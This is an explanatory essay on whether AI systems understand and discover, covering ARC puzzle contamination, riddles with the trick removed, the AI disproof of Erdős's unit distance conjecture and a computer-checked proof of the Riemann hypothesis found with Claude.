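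An unintended rule may not be a failure, since the intended rule is the one that people tend to prefer among those that fit the examples. Beger and colleagues accept that unintended rules are not incorrect, but they argue that a system needs concepts like ours to generalise as we expect and explain itself to us. A scientist looking for unfamiliar patterns in data might still prefer a system with a different inductive bias.

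### Practice on similar puzzles

Beger and colleagues' main experiment used models from 2025, but they also ran a smaller experiment with the newer GPT-5.2 on the original ARC puzzles. They replaced each digit with a symbol, such as "?" for 1 and "&" for 2, and left everything else the same. Accuracy fell from 77–81% to 63–67% on ARC-AGI-1, and from about 23% to 13–17% on ARC-AGI-2. This change should not have affected a solver that treated the digits as arbitrary labels.

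They suspect that training on ARC puzzles adapted the model to the usual digits. Symbols may instead be harder for a language model to process. Repeating the swap on a new kind of grid puzzle that no model could have practised would help distinguish the two explanations.

Other evidence also suggests that models have trained on ARC. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, while solving a puzzle, referred to green as 3 and magenta as 6. These are the correct ARC codes, but the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor any colours. The test puzzles are private, so the model probably hadn't memorised their answers. But a developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times. A private puzzle may then closely resemble one that the model has practised. The model may still be using a real abstraction,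 but its score no longer measures how efficiently it learns something new.

ARC Prize tried to prevent this in the third version by making the private games harder than the public ones and different in kind. Opus 5's results suggest that practice may still have played a part. Anthropic developed the model after the format of the games had become public. The Decoder compares its large gain over the earlier Opus 4.8 on ARC-AGI-3 with its much smaller gain on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before its first move, but it scored below Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

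Ning thinks this pattern is consistent with Opus 5 having been trained on similar games, though we can't tell from Witness what data Anthropic used. If he is right, Opus 5 has learned many typical game rules but still has trouble with unusual combinations of them. That would be a failure of compositional generalisation in a model with an excellent score on a test of abstraction.

### Riddles with the trick removed

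Another way to check whether a model is repeating something familiar is to change a well-known problem so that the usual answer no longer works. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) did this with 30 riddles in *The Riddle Riddle*. In one, two fathers and two sons catch three fish and have one each, which works because they are only three people, a grandfather, a father and a son. The altered version, in which they catch four fish, has no trick. Two fathers and two sons can be four people, and the familiar answer would leave one fish over.

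Fascendini and colleagues gave both versions of all 30 riddles to nine models, ten times each. They also gave 100 people three original riddles and three altered ones.

| | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Average of nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

People often missed the trick in the original riddles but usually noticed when an altered riddle had none. Models had the opposite difficulty, and about 91% of their errors on altered riddles came from looking for a trick that wasn't there.

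People who read the same altered riddles mostly gave the plain answer, which weakens the objection that the wording is misleading. The objection is that "How is this possible?" implies there is something to explain, so a model's search for a trick is a sensible response to what the speaker seems to want.

To test whether memory was responsible, Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of each original riddle and asked it to continue the text word for word. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43% of the riddles almost exactly. The better a model remembered a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version.

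However, Gemini 3.1 Pro had memorized as many riddles as Opus 4.6 and still got 86% of the altered ones right, so memorizing the familiar answer evidently doesn't always lead a model to repeat it. Fascendini and colleagues tested all nine models without extended reasoning, so it is less clear how the others would do if they could check their first answer.

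## Have AI systems made new connections out of existing knowledge?

Riddles and grid puzzles have known answers, so a model may have been trained on very similar ones. Research is a different kind of test, because a discovery may not appear in any text even when all the facts behind it have been published.

The information scientist Don Swanson gave the classic example in 1986, in *Fish Oil, Raynaud's Syndrome, and Undiscovered Public Knowledge*. In people with Raynaud's disease, cold makes the small blood vessels in the fingers and toes close up. One set of medical articles reported that patients often have unusually thick blood and sticky platelets, the cell fragments that help blood to clot. Another set reported that eating fish oil makes blood thinner and platelets less sticky. Together, these findings imply that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's, but no author had suggested it,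 and the two groups of researchers rarely cited each other. In 1989, a small controlled trial found that fish oil did help patients tolerate cold, but only those whose Raynaud's was not caused by another illness.

Swanson's inference has the form of a two-hop question, in which the state of the blood links fish oil to Raynaud's. His achievement was thinking to ask whether fish oil might help with Raynaud's, because the question is easy to answer once asked.

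### Why hadn't language models done the same?

Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh’s Question* quotes the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel asking a scientist in an interview why language models, which have memorised much of what people have written, had not made a single new connection that led to a discovery. Patel said that a moderately intelligent person who knew that much would notice that two things cause the same symptom, and would see a possible cure. The post's author had joked in 2023 that the models probably had made such connections and "we just haven't asked them", but later became less sure.

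Gwern's *LLM Daydreaming* offers two explanations for why language models might struggle to make new connections. Developers freeze a model's weights after training, so it can't build on its own earlier ideas. It also does nothing between requests, and people don't usually ask it to look for a link between two random facts. A person's mind, by contrast, keeps wandering and sometimes finds a connection with something from years ago.

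Gwern proposes a "day-dreaming loop". A program picks two items at random from a store of knowledge, and a model looks for a connection between them that isn't obvious. A second model scores the result from 1 to 10 for novelty, coherence and usefulness. The program adds the best ideas to the store, where they can be combined with other items later.

The difficulty is the cost. A million facts make 500 billion pairs, so looking at each pair once would cost $500 million at a tenth of a cent per pair. Gwern would sample pairs instead, but still suggests that daydreaming could take up to 20 times as much computation as ordinary use. Few customers would pay for that much computation to get an occasional insight.

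In *The Einstein AI model* (2025), Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, thinks the problem lies in what developers train models to be. He compares models to excellent students who can answer any exam question but never doubt the textbook. In his view, they fill gaps between things that people already know. Copernicus had to reject what nearly every source of his time taught, and a model trained to agree with its sources is unlikely to do that. Wolf expected AI to produce a very elegant mathematical proof soon, but he said in advance that he would not count it as the kind of breakthrough he meant.

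Patel and Wolf are asking for different kinds of creativity. Margaret Boden, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, distinguished three kinds in *The Creative Mind* (1990). Combinational creativity puts familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way, as Swanson did. Exploratory creativity finds new possibilities within an established style, as when a composer writes a new fugue. Transformational creativity changes the rules of the style, allowing ideas that were impossible before. Patel's example is combinational and Wolf's is transformational, so a discovery could satisfy Patel but not Wolf.

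### The unit distance problem

The best-documented discovery by an AI system so far is in geometry. In 1946, the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points spaced one unit apart gives $n-1$ pairs. A square grid with the same spacing gives about $2n$, since each point has four nearest neighbours and each pair involves two points.

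The same grid gives more pairs if we count a longer distance. On a grid with spacing 1, each point away from the edge has 12 others at distance 5. Four are directly left, right, above or below, and the other eight are 3 steps along one axis and 4 along the other. Shrinking the grid to a fifth of its size turns these into unit distances, so a large grid has about $6n$ pairs at distance 1.

Some distances occur much more often than others. The best ones are square roots of products of primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4:

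| Square of the distance | Points at that distance from each point |
|---|---|
| 5 | 8 |
| 5 × 13 = 65 | 16 |
| 5 × 13 × 17 = 1,105 | 32 |
| 5 × 13 × 17 × 29 = 32,045 | 64 |
| 5 × 13 × 17 × 29 × 37 = 1,185,665 | 128 |

Each new prime doubles the number of neighbours, but the grid has to be large enough to contain the longer distance. Going from 16 to 32 neighbours takes about 17 times as many points, and going from 64 to 128 takes 37 times as many. Every doubling costs more than the one before. Erdős's grid therefore gives

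$$n^{1+C/\log\log n}$$

pairs, where $C$ is a constant. The second part of the exponent shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, although extremely slowly.

Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better, which would mean that the exponent must approach 1. The best proven limit on the number of pairs is much higher, at a constant times $n^{4/3}$. Joel Spencer, Endre Szemerédi and William Trotter proved it in 1984, and nobody has improved the exponent since.

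In May 2026, OpenAI announced in *An OpenAI model has disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry* that an unreleased model had found arrangements of $n$ points with at least $n^{1+\delta}$ pairs exactly one unit apart, for some fixed $\delta > 0$. The model's proof gave no value for $\delta$, but Will Sawin then showed in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026) that it can be 0.014. At that value, doubling the number of points multiplies the number of pairs by about 2.02. The conjecture implied that any gain over a factor of 2 must shrink toward zero as the number of points grows.

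The gain also matters only for enormous sets. By a rough calculation, the new formula overtakes Erdős's grid when the number of points has something like $10^{21}$ digits.

### From one number system to many

Nine mathematicians from outside OpenAI checked and simplified the proof. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives the shorter version, which starts from the same place as Erdős's grid.

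We can write the grid point $a$ steps across and $b$ steps up as the Gaussian integer $a+bi$, where $a$ and $b$ are whole numbers and $i$ is the square root of −1. Some ordinary primes factor into Gaussian integers, such as $5=(2+i)(2-i)$ and $13=(3+2i)(3-2i)$. To find points at distance $\sqrt{65}$ from zero, we choose one factor from each pair and multiply. For example, $(2+i)(3+2i)=4+7i$ and $(2+i)(3-2i)=8-i$ are both at that distance, because 16 + 49 and 64 + 1 both equal 65. Each further prime that factors this way adds another choice between two factors, so the number of neighbours doubles.

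The new construction uses larger number systems called number fields. For example, adding $\sqrt2$ to the Gaussian system gives numbers of the form $a+b\sqrt2+ci+di\sqrt2$. Each is specified by four ordinary numbers, so the field has degree 4, while the Gaussian system has degree 2. Each number still marks a single point in the plane.

A prime can have more factors in a larger system. Among the Gaussian integers, 17 gives one pair, $(4+i)(4-i)$. With $\sqrt2$ available, it gives two pairs:

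$$17=(1+\sqrt2+i\sqrt2)(1+\sqrt2-i\sqrt2)\,(1-\sqrt2+i\sqrt2)(1-\sqrt2-i\sqrt2)$$

Choosing one factor from each pair can give $1-4i$, which is on the old grid, or $-3+2\sqrt2\,i$, which is not. Both are at distance $\sqrt{17}$ from zero, because 1 + 16 and 9 + 8 both equal 17. In a field of degree $2f$, a suitable prime gives $f$ pairs, so there are $2^f$ ways to choose, and no larger prime is needed.

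In the larger systems, however, the points crowd together. The number $\sqrt2-1$ is about 0.41, and multiplying it by itself repeatedly gives points as close to zero as we like. The construction therefore keeps only numbers that also stay small when we replace $\sqrt2$ with $-\sqrt2$. This turns $\sqrt2-1$ into about −2.41, whose powers grow quickly, so the construction drops nearly all of the crowded points. In geometric terms, it cuts a box out of a regular grid in a space of many dimensions, and the arrangement in the plane is the shadow of that box.

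Now keep the size of the box and the prime the same, and let $f$ grow. The shadow has at most $B^f$ points for some fixed number $B$. If we count each pair twice, once from each end, there are at least $(gB)^f$ unit distances, where $g$ is another fixed number. With $\nu$ for the number of pairs, this gives

$$\frac{\log(2\nu)}{\log n}\;\ge\;\frac{f\log(gB)}{f\log B}\;=\;1+\frac{\log g}{\log B}$$

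Because $f$ cancels, the exponent exceeds 1 by a fixed amount however large the set becomes, provided $g$ is greater than 1. If $B$ were 1,000 and $g$ were 2, the exponent would be about 1.1. In Erdős's grid, the number of points must grow by a larger factor each time the number of neighbours doubles, but here that factor stays the same.

Most of the work in the proof goes into making $g$ greater than 1. In a space of many dimensions, most of a box lies near its edges, where points have fewer neighbours. Some combinations of factors also don't correspond to any number in the system. These losses grow exponentially with $f$ too, so the choices have to outnumber them. The model did this by using several primes at once. Sawin later noticed that a single prime is enough if the construction uses each of its factors many times.

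The proof also needs infinitely many fields whose degree grows while their whole numbers don't become too thinly spread. In the 1960s, Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich showed how to build such "towers" of fields. Alon and colleagues give an example in which the prime 101 breaks up completely at every level.

### How new was the idea?

Most of the ingredients were old. Number theorists had used the same towers for decades, and others had already applied them to error-correcting codes and sphere packing. The method of producing many numbers of length 1 resembles an argument by Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh. Alon and colleagues identify the growing degree as a new ingredient and describe Erdős's grid as the simplest case of the same construction.

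Sawin explains why this step was hard to see. The natural way to generalise the grid is to choose one richer number field and take larger and larger pieces of it. He shows that this gives exactly Erdős's old bound, whichever field one chooses. A mathematician who tried it would conclude that the choice of field makes no difference, and would have no reason to try a sequence of fields. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample using many fields of limited degree. He also thought of letting the degree grow, but found the idea "very scary" because so many quantities change at once and such attempts often fail.

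Thomas Bloom says that finding the counterexample would have required a person to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove what Erdős believed, persist with other number fields, and know enough about towers of fields. Few people met all four conditions. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that the nine authors could have found a counterexample themselves if someone had brought them together to look for one, but nobody had a reason to do so. *AI Solves an 80-Year-Old Erdős Problem*, published by the Mathematical Association of America, likewise credits the model with assuming that Erdős was wrong and trying known approaches until one worked. It adds that a graduate student who had done this would now be a celebrity.

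Timothy Gowers tries to measure the proof's difficulty by the hints an expert would need to find it. The first hint might be to look for a counterexample, the second to generalise the best known construction, and the third to try fields of increasing degree while keeping the primes small. He thinks the full list would be fairly short, and shorter than the list for Larry Guth and Nets Katz's solution of a related problem about distances, which needed several surprising ideas. Arul Shankar is more impressed, and says the model had an original, ingenious idea and carried it through. Tsimerman warns that a finished proof always looks more obvious than it was.

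In Boden's terms, the disproof seems to be both combination and exploration. The model joined number theory to geometry by extending a construction that already linked them. Shankar's description comes closer to a change of rules, because Erdős fixed the number system and varied the primes, and the model did the reverse. But number theorists often make that switch in other problems. Bloom notes that the result provides no powerful new geometric tools, which a proof of the conjecture would probably have required.

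The result is harder to reconcile with Wolf's view that models don't question what they have read. According to Shankar, the model spent most of its written reasoning trying to disprove a conjecture that nearly every source treated as true. One passage suggests that the enormous degree of some number fields is "not just an annoyance but a source of possible counterexamples". But Smithsonian Magazine's *Mathematicians Puzzled Over a Famous Problem for 80 Years* points out that OpenAI published a rewritten summary of the reasoning, so the public can't study the model's actual reasoning. There is also more reason to try to disprove a conjecture than to question a textbook.

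A second system later reached a similar construction. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a setup in which many copies of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro explored the problem over 15 rounds, without internet access, and passed on partial results and failed attempts. The resulting 22-page draft used the same central idea. Google had released the model before OpenAI's announcement, so the model is unlikely to have learned the proof in training. But the developers already knew that a counterexample existed when they ran the test, and even a hint to look for one would have made the problem much easier. The evidence also comes from the developers' account of their own system.

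Gowers had felt relieved that the model found a counterexample instead of a proof, since he could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky. That relief may not last, because OpenAI has released a proof of a well-known statement, the Falconer distance conjecture. The conjecture is, roughly, that a sufficiently rich set of points must produce a whole range of different distances. In November 2026, Inami, Li and colleagues retold the proof in their own words in *On the proof of Falconer distance conjecture*.

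### People reuse the technique

Other people used the model's connection between two areas of mathematics within days, as we would expect if it were real. In *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers*, Bloom, Sawin and colleagues (2026) applied number fields of growing degree to another of Erdős's questions.

Adding two numbers from 1 to 10, which may be the same, gives only 19 different results, but multiplying them gives 42. With the ten powers of two from 1 to 512, multiplication gives only 19 results and addition gives 55, the most possible for ten numbers. Erdős conjectured that a large set always has many sums or many products. More exactly, for a set $A$ with $|A|$ members, the larger of the two counts should be close to $|A|^2$.

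Bloom and colleagues built sets $A$ of real numbers for which the number of different sums and the number of different products both stay below $|A|^{2-c}$, where $c$ is a fixed positive number. They started with a collection $G$ with few different products and a collection $P$ with few different sums, then multiplied every member of $G$ by every member of $P$. With whole numbers, $G$ could be powers of two, but these spread out so fast that the full set has too many different sums.

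Units in number fields are a better choice. A unit is a whole number of the system whose reciprocal is also a whole number of the system. For example, $1+\sqrt2$ is a unit because $(1+\sqrt2)(\sqrt2-1)=1$. The product of two units is always a unit, and a field of high degree has a great many units within a small range. The saving is tiny, with $c$ roughly estimated at 0.00000087. The conjecture may still be true for ordinary whole numbers.

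Bloom and colleagues say that OpenAI's counterexample inspired them to try again. Bloom told a reporter that people are willing to try harder once they know something might be possible. The group used GPT-5.5 Pro as a sounding board early on, and it suggested a short argument that replaced a more complicated one, but they describe the proof as almost entirely human. In June, *More sum-product type counterexamples* (2026) extended the approach to more problems in the same family. Quanta Magazine calls OpenAI's result the first historically significant proof to come from an AI model, and cites this quick reuse as evidence of its influence.

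### How often do the attempts succeed?

Wood points out that a celebrated proof doesn't show how often AI systems have wrongly claimed to prove something. OpenAI found the disproof while testing its model on a collection of Erdős problems, so the right comparison is with all the problems it tried.

Reported successes need checking. In October 2025, OpenAI's Kevin Weil announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. The model had found solutions that other people had already published, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*. This is still useful, since Swanson also worked by searching neglected articles, but the connection between each problem and its solution already existed.

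Some problems are also much easier than others. Bloom's website lists about 1,000 Erdős problems. According to The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed*, about 380 had solutions by September 2025, and people, AI systems or both together solved roughly 50 more in early 2026. Several of those solutions were no harder than a challenging homework exercise.

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results on long-standing problems. The newsletter writer TheZvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes OpenAI's estimate that finding all ten solutions would cost roughly $2,000 in computation at its public prices, or about $200 each. But OpenAI selected these ten successes, so we can't work out the success rate from them.

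Two other results from 2026 do give success rates. With a fixed budget, GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of 68 open Erdős problems, or about 3%. Because the sample is so small, the underlying rate could be from about 0.4% to 10%. In October, OpenAI published *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, with 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that had tried about 4,000 problems. If each manuscript settles one problem, the success rate is about 18%.

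These rates are hard to compare because the October model is different, its problems may have been easier on average, and it may have used more computation on each. The standard of success may also differ, since other mathematicians may not have accepted the result in a manuscript. Many of the manuscripts come with computer-checked proofs, but OpenAI warns that the others could contain errors. Both models failed on most problems. Still, a mathematician who solved 3% of the open problems on such a list would be famous, and failed attempts matter less when each costs little and a computer can identify the successes.

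Success also depends on the kind of mathematics. In Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026), Bloom said that, as far as he knew, AI had done nothing interesting in category theory, a very abstract field that often links distant parts of mathematics. Building new theories would be transformational creativity, and in the same article François Charton of the AI company AxiomMath says this is "completely out of reach right now". Both spoke in May 2026, before most of the results above.

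### Outside mathematics

Experimental science has no quick check like the one for proofs, and the evidence there is weaker. In September 2026, Reuters reported Anthropic's claim that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. The *New York Times* then reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* that a group in Copenhagen had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude.

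The dispute is partly about credit, but it also affects what we can learn from the case about Claude's abilities. If the Copenhagen group had already seen the connection and told Claude about it, Claude contributed much less than if it joined their findings to something they had not considered. Experimenters try to prevent such a leak when they test models on held-out combinations. A full record of what Claude received, and when, would do much to settle the matter.

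Kirgis and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took research questions from two AI papers that were not yet public and gave them to agents based on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' authors rejected both results. A repeat of one study with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome. Two studies are too few to estimate how often agents succeed, and the papers' authors may judge a rival answer to their own question strictly. But the results suggest that an agent can carry out every technical step of a study and still not produce research that specialists accept.

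### Connections that nobody asked for

In nearly all of these cases, a person chose the question. OpenAI gave its model a list of Erdős problems, and writes that "People choose the problems that matter". Liam Price, an amateur mathematician, pasted the statement of another Erdős problem into GPT-5.4 Pro, which found a proof of less than a page using an approach that people had missed for 60 years. Kirgis and colleagues also gave their agents the questions.

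When an AI system starts from a list of open problems, people have already done much of the work of finding interesting questions. Erdős had judged that the unit distance problem was worth solving, and decades of failed attempts had confirmed that it was hard. Swanson had to find an interesting question among countless dull ones, but the model didn't. Daniel Litt observes that the best autonomous results in mathematics have come from systems working through whole lists of problems and solving some of them, whereas a mathematician chooses a few questions out of curiosity.

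But a system given a problem may still have to notice a connection for itself. Nobody told OpenAI's model that towers of number fields were relevant to points in the plane. If a system knows a million facts and the question supplies one, it has about a million possible partners to search. That is far fewer than 500 billion pairs, but the task is much harder than combining functions named in the question. The grid gave the model some guidance, since Erdős's own argument uses number theory. The disproof is therefore good evidence that a model can find the second fact in a connection when given the first, which largely answers Patel, but it is not evidence that a model would have raised the question.

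There is little evidence that AI systems find connections without being asked. The enzyme system may come closest, but the Copenhagen group's account makes that example doubtful. Gwern's loop is a proposal with sample prompts and no results. In Vafa and colleagues' orbit experiment, three models from 2025 failed to identify that Newton's law applied to the numbers they were given. Hardly anyone has tested whether current models can find connections unasked, so these cases don't show that they can't.

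Wolf suggests testing a model on a recent discovery that isn't in its training data, to see whether it asks the right questions. Researchers could use Swanson's case for a version of this test that can be scored. They could train a model only on medical articles from before 1986, ask it, without naming a disease, for ideas worth investigating, and see whether it connected fish oil with Raynaud's. They would also have to count how many other ideas the model produced and how many of those later proved right.

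Mathematics is probably the easiest place to try such a search, because a computer can check the results. In medicine, every promising suggestion would need a trial like the one in 1989. *Beyond the Library* (2026) reports translating the unit distance proof into 14,831 lines of Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check step by step, with only two older results about towers of fields taken as given. But Lean can't check whether a theorem is interesting, so Gwern's second model would still have to pick out the interesting connections.

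## Is a correct result that nobody can follow a case of understanding?

Nine mathematicians could check OpenAI's unit distance proof by reading it, and others were soon reusing its main idea. The most famous AI result of 2026, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, came out in a form that nobody could read. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with Claude and released it on 20 November as about 17 million lines of computer code, with no paper to explain them. By the next day, several programs had checked the proof and found no mistake.

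The Riemann hypothesis is about how regularly the prime numbers are spread out. There are 37,607,912,018 primes up to a trillion, and a smooth formula from the 19th century predicts about 38,000 more than that. The hypothesis implies that the formula's error never grows much faster than the square root of the number in question, which is a million in this case. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859 while studying the zeta function,

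$$\zeta(s)=1+\frac{1}{2^s}+\frac{1}{3^s}+\frac{1}{4^s}+\cdots$$

Here $s$ is a complex number $a+bi$. The series has a finite sum only if $a$ is greater than 1, but a standard method extends the function to other values. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that $a=\tfrac12$ at all its other zeros. A zero with $a=0.6$ would at times make the formula for the primes up to $x$ wrong by roughly $x^{0.6}$, which is about 16 million when $x$ is a trillion.

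### What the checkers established

Alpöge's code is in the proof language Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that this is less circular than having one AI system check another's work, because the kernel applies fixed rules of logic and makes no statistical guesses. Programmers have also written versions of the kernel in several languages, and these are unlikely to share a bug.

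The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declares "full confidence" in the proof. (Mathlib is Lean's shared library of definitions and theorems.) It gives four grounds:

1. Experts had already vetted Mathlib's own statement of the hypothesis.
2. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors.
3. Two independent programs confirmed that the code proves exactly Mathlib's statement.
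4. Several independently written checkers accepted the proof. Two of them come with a formal proof, which assumes standard set theory, that they can't accept a false one.

The third check matters because Lean can't check whether a theorem means what its title suggests. If an author defined "the zeta function" as a function that is never zero, the sentence "every zero has $a=\tfrac12$" would be true but worthless. So volunteers put the statement in a separate file that uses only Mathlib's definitions and compared Alpöge's theorem with it.

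*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a separate check at the University of Waterloo, in which all 175,187 files compiled and the theorems were found to rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. The theorems include a broader version of the hypothesis, for a family of functions similar to $\zeta$.

This is stronger evidence of correctness than a referee's reading usually provides. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a second proof on the same day, a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. One mathematician had been reading it for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people using AI models had reported problems in it. People could therefore read Masullo's argument but not rely on it, which is the reverse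 of their position with Alpöge's proof.

A successful check does not explain why the theorem is true. It also may not apply to any written proof released with the code. Torres summarises a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen argue that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow does not correspond to the written proof. Alpöge's release avoids this problem because it had no written proof. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) had already noted in September that mathematicians were using Lean to claim a theorem before writing it up in a form that others could follow.

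### Alpöge's account of who did what

Alpöge says that he chose the approach and that Claude did much of the hardest work. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he started from Sergei Stepanov's method. Stepanov used it in 1969 to prove a counterpart of the hypothesis in an easier area of mathematics.

The idea behind Stepanov's method is to count the solutions of an equation by building a polynomial that is zero at each of them. A polynomial of degree 12 has at most 12 zeros, so there can be at most 12 solutions. The limit is tighter if the polynomial is zero several times over at each solution, as $(x-2)^3$ is at 2. If there are $N$ solutions, the polynomial has degree $d$ and each zero counts $m$ times, then

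$$mN\le d$$

A polynomial of degree 12 can have at most four triple zeros, so there can be at most four solutions. Calculus detects repeated zeros because the polynomial's derivative is also zero there. But there is no ordinary way to differentiate a whole number such as 17, so the method does not carry over directly to the primes.

Alpöge replaced the repeated zeros with a chain of "theta lifts", operations that turn a function with one kind of symmetry into a function with another. By his account, he had found two ideas in a simpler setting and steered the work towards a similar situation for the primes. Claude then proposed the length of the chain, about $\sqrt{x}$ links for the primes up to $x$, or about a thousand links for the primes up to a million.

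He writes that Claude "far outpaced me" near the end. He also says he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out, and that his description of them, based on a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense". This is one participant's account, and he works for the company that makes Claude. The code does not record who proposed each step. But he had little reason to exaggerate his ignorance, so his admission is good evidence that he could not have explained the whole proof when he released it.

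### How much people can follow now

The outline is already fairly clear. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into three stages:

1. The theta lifts and other tools from number theory show that certain weighted sums over the primes never exceed $x^{1/2+9\varepsilon}$ on a series of intervals stretching as far out as we like. Here $\varepsilon$ can be any small positive number.
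2. A zero with $a$ greater than ½ would make these sums too large. For example, a zero with $a=0.6$ would push them up to about $x^{0.6}$, but with $\varepsilon=0.01$ the limit is $x^{0.59}$.
3. The zeros in question are symmetric about the line $a=\tfrac12$. Since there are none to the right of the line, there are none to the left.

Nearly all the difficulty is in the first stage. The Czech Root.cz report *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes Rubinstein's 15-step explanation, in which one central idea is a conflict between divisibility and size. In the simplest case, a whole number from 0 to 999 that is divisible by 1,000 must be 0. The proof constructs objects that have to be highly divisible but can't be very large, and this eventually gives the exponent ½.

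People and AI systems soon produced longer explanations and a shorter proof:

| Work | Length | What was still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Rubinstein's guide, 22 November | 265 pages | Proofs of 13 numbered hypotheses |
| Compact Lean proof, 25 November | About 76,000 lines | A complete reading by a mathematician |
| Two AI-assisted accounts, by the end of November | 1,687 and 1,155 pages | A full independent review by people |

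On 2 December, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gave a short derivation of the hypothesis from an estimate for a sum over primes, but did not derive the arithmetic bound that the estimate still needs. This is another sign that the difficulty lies in the first stage.

A group at the University of Zagreb used several dozen AI agents for four days to put the whole proof into ordinary mathematical language. Its leader, Siniša Slijepčević, told the Croatian news site srednja.hr (*Velik uspjeh profesora PMF-a*) that the first accounts had covered only the easiest 15–20% of the argument. He says a professional mathematician could now read and check all of it, but would probably need several years. The proof was therefore unreadable when Alpöge released it but readable in principle by December, although machines wrote most of the new text.

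### Is a correct answer enough?

One view is that good performance is all the evidence of understanding we need. Alan Turing defended a version of this in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). We can't look inside other people's minds, so we judge whether they think by what they say and do, and he argued that it is fair to judge machines the same way. By this standard, a system that helps solve the most famous open problem in mathematics has a very strong claim to understanding.

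The classic objection is Blockhead, Ned Block's imaginary machine that looks up its replies in a table. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block supposes that programmers have filled the table with every sensible typed conversation of a certain length. The machine would pass any test of that length without doing anything we would call thinking, and all the intelligence in its replies would belong to the programmers.

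No one could build Block's machine. With just ten sensible remarks at each of 100 turns, its list would contain $10^{100}$ conversations, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Block replies that the machine only has to be conceivable, because he is attacking the idea that intelligence simply consists in the right behaviour. That seems right as philosophy, but the size matters a great deal when we use behaviour as evidence about an actual system, because a system that can't hold the list must be doing something else.

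A table is an especially poor explanation of Alpöge's proof, because someone would have had to find the proof before putting it in the table. A better explanation that doesn't involve understanding would be a machine that writes down every possible piece of Lean code in order of length and runs the checker on each. Since a proof exists, the machine would eventually find it. But even if each of the 76,000 lines in the compact version had only two plausible forms, the number of combinations would have almost 23,000 digits, so Claude and Alpöge must have had a very good sense of which steps were worth trying.

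That does not show that Claude grasped the argument as a whole. A system can make good guesses about the next step, let the checker reject the bad ones, and reach the end by a long detour. There are signs that something like this happened. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge as saying that most of the code was probably unnecessary. Landymore puts the length of a written version at 60,000 pages. Alpöge had first claimed more than 250,000, but later called that figure a joke. But people take detours too, and the first proof of a hard theorem is often much longer than the one in textbooks.

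### Changing the problem

On a more demanding account, understanding something means knowing what would happen if it were different. The philosopher James Woodward made such "what-if-things-had-been-different" questions central to his theory of explanation in *Making Things Happen* (2003). Someone who understands a pendulum can say how long a swing would take if the string were twice as long, which can't be worked out from a table of swing times for one string alone.

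A theorem could not have been false, so in mathematics the questions have to be about the method. A good question for this proof is which step fails for a function that Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn studied in the 1930s. The function has the same kind of symmetry as the zeta function, but some of its zeros are off the line, so a valid proof of the Riemann hypothesis must fail for it. Someone who understands the proof should be able to point to the step that fails. It is presumably in the first stage, because that stage relies on sums over primes, and the zeta function can be written as a product with one factor for each prime, while the Davenport–Heilbronn function cannot.

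Some evidence suggests that the method still works when the problem changes. The original code covers the broader family of functions, and Root.cz reports that the company Axiom Math announced an extension to further number systems on 29 November. The extension assumes three outside results, and at the end of November someone still had to confirm that the code stated them correctly. A fair test of Claude itself would use a fresh session and ask many questions like the one about Davenport and Heilbronn's function, including some where the right answer is that the argument still works. Doing well on these would be better evidence of understanding than the proof is.

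### A shorter proof and a clearer one

Other philosophers connect understanding with compression. Newton's law of gravitation, for example, replaces separate rules for planets, tides and falling stones. Daniel Wilkenfeld argues in *Understanding as Compression* (2019) that a person who understands something can keep a small amount in mind and work out the rest from it.

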